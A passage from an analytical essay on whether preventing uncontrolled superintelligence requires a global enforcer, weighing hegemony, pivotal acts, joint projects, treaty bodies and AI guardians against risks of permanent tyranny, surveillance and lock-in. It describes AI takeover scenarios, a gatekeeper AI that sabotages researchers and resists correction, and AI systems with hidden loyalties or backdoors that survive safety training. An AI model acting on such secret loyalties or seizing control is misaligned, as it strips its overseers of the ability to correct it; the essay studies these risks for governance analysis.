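Rendall and colleagues recommend cooperating on safety research and sharing the results, much as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This would help every developer who wants to keep control, but do little about those who don't care. They also expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Their paper is a strong argument against getting an enforcer by racing, but it doesn't show that the world could do without one.

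If a hegemon did succeed, the greatest threat to its control would be its own domestic politics. If each American presidential election had a 5 per cent chance of producing a government that abandoned enforcement, enforcement would have only a 54 per cent chance of surviving twelve elections, or about half a century. Amadori and colleagues also question whether the winner of an AI race would remain stable internally. A country might protect enforcement by removing it from voters' control, but then fewer people would control the most powerful machine in the world.

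### A laboratory that acts alone

A company could try to prevent uncontrolled rivals with a single operation. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that whoever first builds an AI they can safely use must carry out a pivotal act to stop other people from building one that destroys the world. He expects about five other actors to be able to build such an AI within two years of the leader. Even if the largest developers all agreed to hold back, weaker ones would still build it later, unless hardware and software progress both stopped everywhere.

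Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is destroying all the world's GPUs. He says he does not advocate it, but uses it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and calls it a slight overestimate. He also argues that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe, because a harmless AI couldn't stop anyone. An AI able to hunt down every GPU could also kill everyone if its makers had made a mistake, and they couldn't practise the operation a thousand times first because people would notice.

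AI researchers also use "pivotal act" more broadly for any event that drastically improves humanity's long-run prospects. For example, an AI might scan the brains of fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy could then do more than 190 years of alignment work in a week. The copies might find a method that any careful developer could use to build AI safely, but somebody would still have to stop the careless developers.

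In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch argues against the idea that the first laboratory to build a safe AGI should shut down the others by force. He agrees with its premises that AGI could cause human extinction and that somebody will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it.

Critch mainly objects that the plan does harm years before anyone can carry it out. The laboratory has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Some of them leave and tell others about it. Other laboratories then fear for their property and even physical safety, so they race harder and take more risks. If the laboratory does get a powerful AI, its staff will want to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.

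He wants laboratories to show alarming new abilities to neutral outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology. He also wants humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear weapons that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. But AI developers should not be the ones who plan to build them.

One commenter doubted that demonstrations would persuade governments, because governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though people understand plagues much better than AI and the research makes far less money. The commenter also thought acting alone would be far easier than getting governments to act together. Critch replied that this neglected the harm done by planning to act alone. The commenter answered that acting alone was still several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for how others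 would react to the plan. The commenter gave no calculation, so the claim is better evidence of some people's pessimism about governments than of how likely acting alone is to succeed.

Another commenter asked what the laboratory would do the day after it destroyed the GPUs. Every government would consider it an enemy, and countries would rebuild their chip factories. The laboratory's AI would have to be able to defeat all their armies, and the laboratory might then have to govern the world to keep society from collapsing. The first commenter suggested nanomachines that would keep destroying GPUs and be very hard to eradicate. The reply was that people would find ways around the machines' definition of a GPU.

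This exchange supports premise 5. If rebuilding takes ten years, as Scher and colleagues estimate it might for a single country, destroying the world's chips would delay rivals by perhaps a decade. Preventing rivals after that requires a permanent organisation that governments can't remove, and a company that ran one would be a singleton or very close to it.

Critch's follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through separate acts. This would require more coordination but involve less extreme risk. It remains unclear whether the institutions could prevent uncontrolled rivals without giving one institution the final say.

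### A joint project with exclusive rights

Countries could build superintelligence together and forbid anyone to build it separately. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support a highly secure laboratory, share the benefits fairly and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could continue to develop narrow AI. The proposal leaves aside how to get states to agree and what rules the moratorium would need.

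MAGIC would be the sole owner of advanced AI, but its member states would enforce that monopoly. The consortium could not find or close a secret laboratory by itself.

Later proposals change the timing or scope of the monopoly. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and others, would prohibit superintelligence for twenty years while countries built the institutions to manage it. Miles Brundage has called for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory that European states run jointly. William MacAskill's 2026 version would give the joint project a monopoly on only the most dangerous kinds of AI development. This would leave less to police, but somebody would have to decide which kinds to include, and the answer could change with every new discovery.

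Rivals might accept a joint project because fighting would leave them worse off. Hoffman describes how two AIs in conflict could negotiate a surrender. If the weaker one holds 30 per cent of their combined resources, the stronger one could change its goals so that it spends up to that share on what the weaker one wants. States can't rewrite their goals like this, but they could get a similar result with fixed shares in a joint project. Bostrom writes that a singleton created before anyone has won might distribute benefits more equally than one formed afterwards.

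The project's voting rule would determine how easy it was to capture. Suppose the project has five members who decide independently, each with a 90 per cent chance of supporting action against a real threat and a 5 per cent chance of supporting some particular misuse. The results are as follows.

| Votes needed to act | Chance of acting against a real threat | Chance of approving the misuse |
|---|---|---|
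| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.00003% |

A majority rule does well on both counts, but only because the members are independent. If one country can tell two others how to vote, it controls the project. Joint projects can also be very unequal. The American partner in Intelsat, an international satellite consortium set up in 1964, started with 61 per cent of the shares. A superintelligence project with the same division might be easier to agree on, since the United States would give up less, but it would be hard to distinguish from American hegemony.

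The host country could also ignore the votes and seize the laboratory. For atomic energy, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which preceded the Baruch plan in 1946, proposed that an international authority spread its plants across many countries. A state that seized the plants on its own territory would then alert the others without leaving them defenceless. This works less well for AI, because a state that seizes one data centre may get a complete copy of the weights. The project could split the weights between countries so that no site held them all, but this would probably make the system much slower.

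The start would be the most dangerous period. Countries would have to close their own laboratories before they knew whether the joint one would work, and any country that suspected the others of keeping a secret project would want to keep one too. If the joint laboratory then lost control of its superintelligence, nobody else would have one to contain it with.

Whether the project is a singleton depends on who does the enforcing. As long as the project needs its members' police and soldiers, the members can stop it by withholding them. Once its superintelligence can find and disable rival projects without their help, the members control the project only through their votes and any off switch they have kept.

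### A treaty body with its own force

A treaty body could police superintelligence without building its own. In 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. But if the agency's inspectors found a violation, someone would still have to stop it.

The 1945 United Nations Charter was meant to give the Security Council armed forces, which member states undertook to provide under special agreements. No state has ever concluded such an agreement, so the Council depends on countries willing to fight each time it authorises a war, as it did against Iraq in 1990.

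Some agreements survive without an enforcer because the parties expect to deal with each other again. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that this won't work for AI. In the standard theory, cooperation can last if the parties are patient, the relationship has no end and each can see what the others do. A state that expects superintelligence to settle everything has little reason to protect a long-term relationship. Dasdan's preliminary paper, written with AI assistance, concludes that AI will be harder to control than nuclear weapons were. Its claim that verification is impossible is too strong, since investigators can already find most large data centres that nobody is trying to hide, but its point about patience is sound.

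A treaty body with enforcement powers could enter any building, order operators to shut down their chips, and destroy the chips of those who refused. It could hold the emergency weapons that Critch doesn't want AI developers to have. It would also need money that members couldn't cut off during a dispute. A levy on advanced chips would be an obvious source, but if the body could collect it from unwilling states, it would have a power to tax, even if a small one.

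Great powers are a much bigger obstacle. A few thousand soldiers might be enough to close a data centre in a small country. But the treaty body would have to overcome a nuclear arsenal to close one in the United States or China against the government's will. It could do this only if the great powers disarmed, if its other members were willing to risk nuclear war, or if it had superintelligent weapons. Each of these would make it far more powerful than any existing international organisation.

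States may become willing to create such a body after a disaster. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war. But a disaster large enough to persuade the great powers might also permanently end human control. Frightened governments might also hurriedly hand over powers that they couldn't later take back.

### An AI guardian

The enforcer could be an AI. In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI nanny", a system only somewhat smarter than people that would delay more powerful AI until people understood it better. It would have a worldwide surveillance network and an army of robots. Its design would discourage it from quickly changing its goals or making itself smarter, and from doing things that a large majority of people would oppose. It would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

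The physicist Max Tegmark described a "gatekeeper" in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, a superintelligence whose only goal is to prevent the creation of another while interfering as little as possible. It might begin by spreading the idea that people are better off without superintelligence. If researchers persisted, it could distract them, sabotage their work, or perhaps use nanotechnology to erase their memories of it.

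A guardian could have all four powers. It could watch everywhere at once and act within seconds, nobody could bribe it, and it would not lose power in an election. Bostrom describes an almost undetectable machine of this kind and counts it as a singleton.

But nobody would control Tegmark's gatekeeper, because people who could stop it could also allow a rival to be built. It would block obedient superintelligences as well as uncontrolled ones, so the only superintelligence in the world would be one that obeyed nobody. People would keep control of their governments, companies and weaker AI systems, which may be most of what they wanted to protect, but they would have given up control of superintelligence to do so.

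A guardian could instead permit obedient systems and stop only uncontrolled ones. It would have to judge whether a system was really under control, which is much harder than detecting whether a superintelligence exists. If it judged wrongly, it might destroy a system that millions of people depended on, or leave a dangerous one running.

The guardian's makers could also include an off switch that worked only if, say, four of five governments used it together. A reliable switch of this kind would make the guardian a tool of those governments and give them back most of the control that a gatekeeper takes away. But a rival superintelligence could try to persuade four governments to use it. An expiry date has a similar weakness, because anyone who wanted to build a rival could wait for it or try to block the renewal.

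Goertzel's nanny would stay only slightly smarter than people, which makes it easier to understand, but it might miss a hidden project that used discoveries it couldn't follow. Tegmark's gatekeeper would keep improving itself and so should stay ahead of rivals, but its makers would have to get its goal right before it became too intelligent for them to check. Yudkowsky's objection to pivotal acts applies fully here, because a guardian's makers can't safely rehearse giving it control of the world. A mistake in a pivotal act might become obvious at once, whereas a guardian with a slightly wrong goal could spend centuries preventing people from correcting it.

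### Whether a narrow enforcer would stay narrow

People who distrust all four forms often argue that an enforcer with one task would have to keep taking on more. As better algorithms made small computers dangerous, it would have to watch those too, and then the research behind the algorithms. If people discussed that research in private, it would have reason to read their messages. It would also have reason to suppress political movements to abolish it.

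An enforcer would have to watch smaller sites as the compute needed for a dangerous system fell. If that compute fell threefold a year, and the smallest dangerous site started at 10 megawatts, it would shrink to 0.1 megawatts in about four years. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates in which there are 20 to 30 times as many data centres above 0.1 megawatts as above 10 megawatts, so the number of sites to inspect would grow by the same factor. After that, the enforcer would have to inspect computers in ordinary offices.

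An enforcer might also find it hard to justify ignoring other dangers. If it already searched every laboratory, people would ask why it allowed research on engineered plagues. Goertzel's nanny has a much broader task from the start, because he also wants it to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.

The usual reply is that limited monopolies on force already exist. Every stable state forbids private armies, yet some of those states have free newspapers, competing parties and many religions. A monopoly on force enables a government to control these things but doesn't make it do so. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would behave like a large human bureaucracy and keep expanding its powers. He writes that some singletons would, but others might not.

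International nuclear inspections are a closer comparison. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up an agreement that gave them access to more sites and information. The agency's work became more intrusive, but it didn't start regulating unrelated matters such as the press or taxes. Each state had to accept the agreement separately, and some never did.

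The reply therefore works fairly well against the fear that an enforcer must take over unrelated parts of life, but less well against the fear that its original task will become more and more intrusive, because better algorithms could require even an honest enforcer to intrude further. The right to refuse kept nuclear inspectors within limits, but it would be unacceptable if one hidden project could end human control. An enforcer could safely do less over time only if defences against uncontrolled systems improved faster than those systems became cheaper to build.

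### The smallest authority that could do the job

The smallest authority that could plausibly prevent uncontrolled superintelligence would be a treaty body with that single task. States could keep their own superintelligences if they showed they controlled them. No single member could block or shut down the body's inspections, and a majority of members could order it to disable a project anywhere. It would have a small guaranteed income and no say over borders, speech or trade in other goods. Its powers would lapse after perhaps twenty years unless members renewed them, in case better defences had made the body unnecessary.

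Such a body could deal with companies, cults, criminals and most governments. It would not be a singleton in Bostrom's full sense, because its members would still run their own countries and could abolish it together.

The hard case is a great power that refuses to obey. If the body can force the United States or China to close a data centre, it can probably force either of them to do other things too. It would then have the abilities of a singleton, and only its voting rules and the people who apply them would prevent it from ruling the great powers. If it can't force them to close a data centre, it doesn't prevent rivals everywhere, so it isn't the authority that premise 4 describes. Premise 5 is therefore nearly true if "everywhere" includes the territory of the great powers.

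A global authority may only need to prevent uncontrolled rivals outside the great powers, while those powers watch each other. This weaker arrangement fails mainly when a superintelligence deceives a nuclear-armed government, or the government hides its loss of control, and the other powers can neither persuade that government nor contain the system from outside. A full singleton would remove that danger only if it had enough power to disarm any government on Earth.

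## The price in concentrated power

An authority powerful enough to disarm any government can also rule all of them. If it succeeded in preventing uncontrolled superintelligence forever, the people who command it would have more power than anyone in history, and nobody outside could take that power from them.

If one person became dictator of the world, humans would still be in control in the narrow sense, so the outcome would count as a success under the argument for a singleton. But most people who want human control want it so that people in general can shape their own lives, and a permanent dictatorship would defeat much of that purpose.

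### Rulers who need nobody's help

Dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power in Moscow and failed, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, each with a 95 per cent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that they all go along is about 0.6 per cent. If machines replace all but three of them, the chance rises to about 86 per cent. Real officers watch what the others do, but a coup with fewer participants still gives people fewer chances to refuse.

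*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways a small group could exploit this. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally and ignore the law. An executive might have engineers train a system that seems to serve its users but is secretly loyal to the executive and would help them seize power. If that system designed its successors, it could pass the hidden loyalty on to all of them, including those that armies buy. A small group might also have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

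A global enforcer would make each of these easier. It would need machines that can overpower any army, and it may be the only body allowed to own them. It would also have good reasons to keep their design secret, which would make hidden loyalties harder to find.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxpayers, like soldiers, could lose their influence if automated companies funded the whole government. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AI with human-level abilities radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

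Even without a singleton, a president could use AI to seize power in one country while the rest of the world stayed free. Only the danger that enforcement adds should therefore count against it. The main added danger is that a successful coup would capture every country at once and leave no one able to reverse it.

### Why a tyranny might never end

Foreign armies have overthrown some dictatorships, and others softened when the ruler died. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan studied the most extreme regimes, which try to control every part of life. The Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less fanatical.

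Caplan explained on the economics site Econlib (2005) why such regimes find it hard to choose fanatical successors. To keep up with freer rivals, they have to let promising officials see how the rest of the world lives, which weakens those officials' faith in the system. Caplan concluded that the great dangers are any technology that solves the problem of succession and any political movement towards world government.

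A superintelligence might solve the problem of succession by extending the ruler's life or by following the ruler's instructions after death. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution run by AI could faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Its founders would record their values in great detail, perhaps with digital copies of human minds for the AIs to consult in doubtful cases. The institution would keep copies of this record in many places and compare them to find and repair errors. It could also test its AI officials against the record and restore an earlier version of any that had drifted.

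Random corruption of its records wouldn't end such a regime. If it keeps ten archives, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption in any year, and repairs damaged ones every year from the others, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. Keeping copies doesn't protect against a mistake that they all share, such as an ambiguous instruction that the AIs come to read differently as the world changes.

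Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assume that the institution can defend itself against outsiders, which they think it could if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. A singleton would meet that condition from the start.

The claim remains speculative. An earlier post on the blog Cold Takes, *Weak point in "most important century"*, identified lock-in as a weak part of the blog's own argument about AI, with a "pretty hand-wavy" discussion and no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-In* supplies much of the missing detail, but nobody can test whether an institution would last a million years.

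An essay in Palladium magazine argues that a lasting singleton is impossible. It claims that organisations hold together mainly while they face outside resistance. Inside a world power, the army, the intelligence agencies and the big industries would have no common enemy, so each would compete for independence from the others. Wars between them would destroy any values that didn't help win. The essay adds that values become obsolete as they succeed, because they change the world that gave them their meaning. It also cites theorems in logic, such as Gödel's, that limit what a system can prove about itself.

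Those theorems rule out certain kinds of proof, but a regime can last without proving that it will. The point about factions is stronger, since human empires do tend to split, but it applies less clearly to AI officials that are copies of one another and have no ambitions of their own. If the essay is right, a singleton is still a bad choice, because its enforcement would eventually collapse along with its tyranny, and the factions fighting over what remained would have superintelligent weapons.

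Caplan and the Palladium essay could both be right, though they seem to disagree about whether outsiders strengthen or weaken a regime. A hostile neighbour can unite a country, while a free and prosperous one can make the country's officials doubt their own system, and a singleton would have neither kind of neighbour.

It would also leave people nowhere to go. Roughly three million people left East Germany for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, which put pressure on the government. One of the main objections in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* is that people harmed by a world government's policies could not "vote with their feet". The paper also argues that voters would know even less about a world government than about a national one, because each of several billion voters would have almost no influence on the result and so little reason to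 study what the government was doing.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* warns that totalitarian rulers could capture the bodies that monitor and enforce rules on dangerous technology. It doesn't consider this outcome particularly likely, because a regime that tried to make itself permanent would face technical problems and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world. This is much less reassuring about a successful global enforcer than about a dictatorship in one country, because the enforcer would already have solved many of the technical problems and overcome the rest of the world.

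### Surveillance

East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people. Watching the whole world as closely would take about 45 million staff, but AI could do most of the work. People speak around 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. A model with 50 billion active weights needs about 10¹¹ operations per token. Reading a transcript of everything eight billion people say would therefore take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day.

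At the rate assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, that would take about 200,000 H100 chips, equal to about 1 per cent of the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that already exist. Recording everyone would be much harder than reading the transcripts, although most people already carry a microphone. The system's purpose depends on its instructions, which is worrying because software that searches conversations for plans to train a dangerous AI could be switched the next day to searching for criticism of the government.

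An enforcer might not need something like this until better algorithms made small computers dangerous. Bostrom argued that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against a wide range of dangerous technologies. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects to treating these measures as a cure for everything. A reader replied that Bostrom also discusses their drawbacks and considers the case for them only about as strong as the probability that the world is vulnerable. On that reasoning, someone who expects defences to keep up with dangerous technology has little reason to accept mass surveillance.

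### Too much control and too little

If the whole world follows one set of rules, nobody can learn by comparing the results of different rules. If every country bans a harmless technology, nobody sees what it would have done. Suppose ten countries decide independently whether to allow each new technology, and each has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly banning a useful one. The chance that all ten ban it is about 0.0006 per cent, but a single authority with the same judgement would ban it for everyone 30 per cent of the time.

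Letting countries decide independently is dangerous when a technology could destroy everyone. If each of ten countries has a 90 per cent chance of correctly banning it, the chance that all ten do is only 35 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a single authority. The AI Safety Book, an online textbook, describes a similar trade-off in access to the most advanced AI systems. Members of the public may misuse them if everyone has access, but officials and elites may use them to lock in their own values if only a small group does.

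Carlsmith describes people who think about the far future as caught between the dangers of too little control and too much. With too little, competition may favour bad values or let someone build a weapon that kills everyone. But preventing these outcomes involves rules against some kinds of growth, reproduction or military power, and perhaps against creating certain minds at all. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

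Carlsmith warns that people who ask for more control tend to picture their favourite version of it and may get a much worse one. The extreme case is full totalitarianism. An authority might also become incompetent and protect its position by crushing newcomers who would have done better, as guilds and monopolies do. Or the world could settle into a single culture that has stopped exploring and can't adapt when something goes wrong.

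He also doubts that anyone could constrain competition so thoroughly. The authority would have to foresee threats, manage conflicts among its own members and keep its values from drifting, while leaving people room to learn and change their minds. The competitive pressure it was meant to stop could also reappear inside it and favour officials who value power for its own sake.

Carlsmith still favours some constraint. His warnings matter less for an enforcer that acts only against uncontrolled superintelligence and leaves countries free to differ in everything else, as long as its role stays that narrow.

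### When enforcement is worth its price

A simple formula shows what people would have to believe to accept the bargain. Let r be the chance that rivals end human control if nobody prevents them, and r′ the chance that human control ends even with an enforcer. Let t be the added chance that enforcement leads to lasting tyranny, given that control survives. Finally, let v be how bad tyranny is compared with losing control, so that v is 1 if they are equally bad. Enforcement is better if

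r′ + (1 − r′)tv < r

The left side is the expected loss with an enforcer and the right side is the expected loss without one. Rearranging gives a break-even t of (r − r′) / ((1 − r′)v). If r is 0.5, r′ is 0.1 and v is 0.8, this is 0.4/0.72, or about 0.56. Enforcement would then be worth having even with a 50 per cent chance of lasting tyranny.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show where people disagree.

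| View | r | r′ | v | Enforcement is better if t is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Defences would usually hold without an enforcer | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| An enforcer would miss most dangerous rivals | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.21 |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as losing control | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Tyranny is much less bad than losing control | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Any value |
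| Rivals would almost certainly win | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Any value |

Vitalik Buterin, who expects good defences, would choose a low r, while Otto Barten, who expects attackers to win, would choose a high one. They could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on how terrible a world dictatorship would be.

Caplan is one of the few writers to have put a number on t. On Econlib (2008) he quoted his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His chapter also puts the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and at 25 per cent if it falls to one. The difference gives a t of about 0.25.

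With the other numbers from the first row of the table, the expected loss under enforcement is then 0.28, well below 0.5. But Caplan admits he is guessing, and he wasn't considering a world government with an obedient superintelligence, which would make tyranny easier to impose and harder to end. If accounting for this more than doubled his estimate, enforcement would no longer be worth it.

The chance of tyranny, t, also depends on how long the enforcer lasts. If someone has a 1 per cent chance of capturing it each year, t is 0.18 after 20 years and reaches 0.56 after about 81. A temporary enforcer is therefore much better than a permanent one, provided that defences are good enough by the time it ends.

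### Tyrants who lose control

The formula treats tyranny and loss of control as separate outcomes, but tyranny could lead to loss of control. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, readers considered that if AIs conquered a country on someone's orders and then handed it over, this would suggest they were obedient. One commenter thought a coup would more often give misaligned AIs a chance to take control. People who use AIs to seize power have to trust them with it, and can't easily rely on other humans to keep the AIs in check.

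Suppose 30 per cent of those who capture the enforcer later lose control of its superintelligence. The average badness of a capture then rises from 0.8 to 0.86, and the break-even t falls only from 0.56 to 0.52. The change matters much more to people who think tyranny is mild. With v at 0.3, enforcement is now better only if t is below about 0.87, whereas without the added risk it was better at any value of t.

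The value of r′ could also rise over time. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent, as the absence of nuclear war has made people complacent about nuclear deterrence. An enforcer that had stopped every rival for decades might grow careless about its own superintelligence. If that system escaped, it could become the ruler and control the enforcer's entire arsenal.

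### Whether tyranny would be worse than losing control

Some people would rather face uncontrolled rivals than create an institution that could rule forever. Caplan calls totalitarianism the "greater threat" and worries that people will bring it about by turning to world government to prevent other disasters. He thinks the history of totalitarian regimes shows that people underrate moderation and inaction. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2017) also treats global governance as a problematic answer to existential threats.

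Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, though he acknowledges that people can at least survive a tyranny. The Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of its people than any other totalitarian regime, yet about three quarters of Cambodians were still alive after three years. Survivors can rebuild a free society, which extinction would make impossible.

The disagreement depends partly on how long the tyranny would last. A regime with a 0.5 per cent chance of collapsing each year lasts 200 years on average. That would be horrifying for the people who lived through it, but it would be a small part of a future that might last millions of years. Someone who cares about that whole future should therefore set v low if tyrannies always end, and near or above 1 if AI can make one permanent. Evidence about lock-in affects both t and v.

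Whether concentrated power is worth accepting also depends on what losing control would be like. If uncontrolled superintelligences killed everyone, only a very cruel tyranny could be worse. If they mostly ignored people, or traded with them, many people might prefer that to a human dictator who wanted to punish dissent. Carlsmith thinks even a future of ruthless competition might keep some things people value, since intelligence, cooperation and perhaps consciousness could help competitors win.

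80,000 Hours notes that if advanced AI systems deserve moral consideration, an oppressive state could make them suffer to advance its aims. Such a state could run far more of these systems than there have ever been people, which could raise v well above 1.

### Safeguards against abuse

Safeguards could lower t, but they have to restrain the commanders of the world's most powerful organisation. One safeguard is to require several people or governments to approve every use of force. In the earlier example of a joint project with five independent members, majority voting cut the chance of approving a particular misuse to 0.12 per cent.

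This works only while the members stay independent. Today a small country can vote against a large one because it has its own police, courts and borders. If three of the five members could order the enforcer to arrest the other two, they could rule alone, and two of the three might later do the same to the third. The rules would have to forbid any majority from removing a member, and the enforcer's machines would have to refuse an order to do so.

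Dividing authority also slows decisions. Robert Kennedy, who helped decide the American response to the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that the government would probably have taken a far riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses his remark to show the danger of rushing major decisions. If an uncontrolled system could spread within minutes, members would have to let the enforcer act first and review its actions later, when it might already have imprisoned the wrong people.

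#### Systems that refuse unlawful orders

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers build AI systems that refuse to help anyone seize power, and that outsiders check these systems for secret loyalties. Such a system can't fear for its family or accept a bribe, so it might refuse more reliably than a soldier. It would also refuse everywhere it was deployed, whereas a dictator can replace a disobedient regiment with a loyal one.

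But whoever has the weights can retrain the system, so retraining would need the same divided approval as using force. Hidden loyalties are even harder to deal with because, like the backdoors in Canale's pilot, they may survive general safety training.

The machine also needs a way to identify unlawful orders. In 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, so much of what the government did afterward was legal in form. A system that obeyed the law as it stood would have helped that government, but one that judged for itself whether a law was legitimate would have more independence than many people want a superintelligence to have.

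#### Rotation and expiry

Regular changes of leadership give each leader less time to take over, but they also give more people the chance to try. A century has five leaders if each serves for 20 years and 25 if each serves for four. The shorter terms reduce the risk over the century only if each leader is less than about a fifth as likely to take over. That is plausible when a coup requires years of appointing loyal generals, but an obedient superintelligence might need only weeks to plan and carry one out. Placing staff from many countries in every control room would help more, because conspirators would then have to win over people with different loyalties.

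Expiry clauses have a mixed history. Roman dictators held emergency power for at most six months, and for about three centuries they gave it up. They depended on citizen soldiers and other politicians' goodwill. Hitler's Enabling Act had a four-year limit, but by 1937 the parliament that voted on its renewal contained almost nobody willing to oppose him. An expiry clause that allows renewal by vote offers little protection once the authority can choose who votes.

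It would be safer if the authority's equipment stopped working by default. Its chips could require a new code every year from each of several countries, so that any one of them could end the arrangement by not sending its code. The codes would have to be kept out of the authority's reach, which would be hard when the authority has a superintelligence and the countries don't.

The length of the term matters too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. At that pace, a 20-year mandate would cover as much technological change as the last two centuries did, and the people voting on its renewal might face conditions that its founders could hardly have foreseen.

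#### Sharing power before anyone wins

States could also agree on how to share the enforcer's power before they know which of them will lead, while each still has reason to accept fair terms. This is probably the best time to adopt the other safeguards, because a leader who already has a decisive advantage has no reason to agree to divided approval or an expiry date.

But the bargain's fairness depends on who makes it. A dictator negotiating it doesn't know whether his country will win the race, but he knows that he rules it, and he will insist on terms that keep him in power. Even elected governments might protect one another against their own voters. Citizens would need guarantees, such as free elections to choose the people who hold the votes and courts that can publish what the enforcer has done.

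### Safeguards without outside support

Safeguards against ordinary governments usually have some force behind them. Courts rely on police who obey them, and dissidents can publish from abroad. By definition, a singleton can defeat any challenge to its supremacy, so no foreign power could rescue its courts or protect its critics. Its constitution might still let voters dismiss the people in charge, but if those people refused to go, the outcome would depend on whose orders the machines followed.

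Nearly every safeguard that survives therefore depends on the machines refusing orders. Divided approval works if they reject an order from too few members, elections work if they stop obeying the loser, and an expiry date works if they shut down when it arrives. Building such machines means giving up some control, because no single person could command them, though people would still control them jointly through the rules. But changing the rules raises the same problem as switching off a treaty's superintelligent inspectors, since a large majority able to do either could also vote to oppress everyone else.

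The alternative is to accept a weaker enforcer and keep some outside support for the safeguards. If great powers watched one another and jointly stopped everyone else, several governments would remain strong enough to resist a captured enforcer, and dissidents would have somewhere to go. Suppose this raises r′ from 0.1 to 0.2 but lowers t from 0.25 to 0.05. With v at 0.8, the expected loss falls from 0.28 to about 0.23. The weaker enforcer remains the better choice until r′ reaches 0.25, beyond which the additional uncontrolled systems it lets through would add more expected loss than the reduction in tyranny removes.
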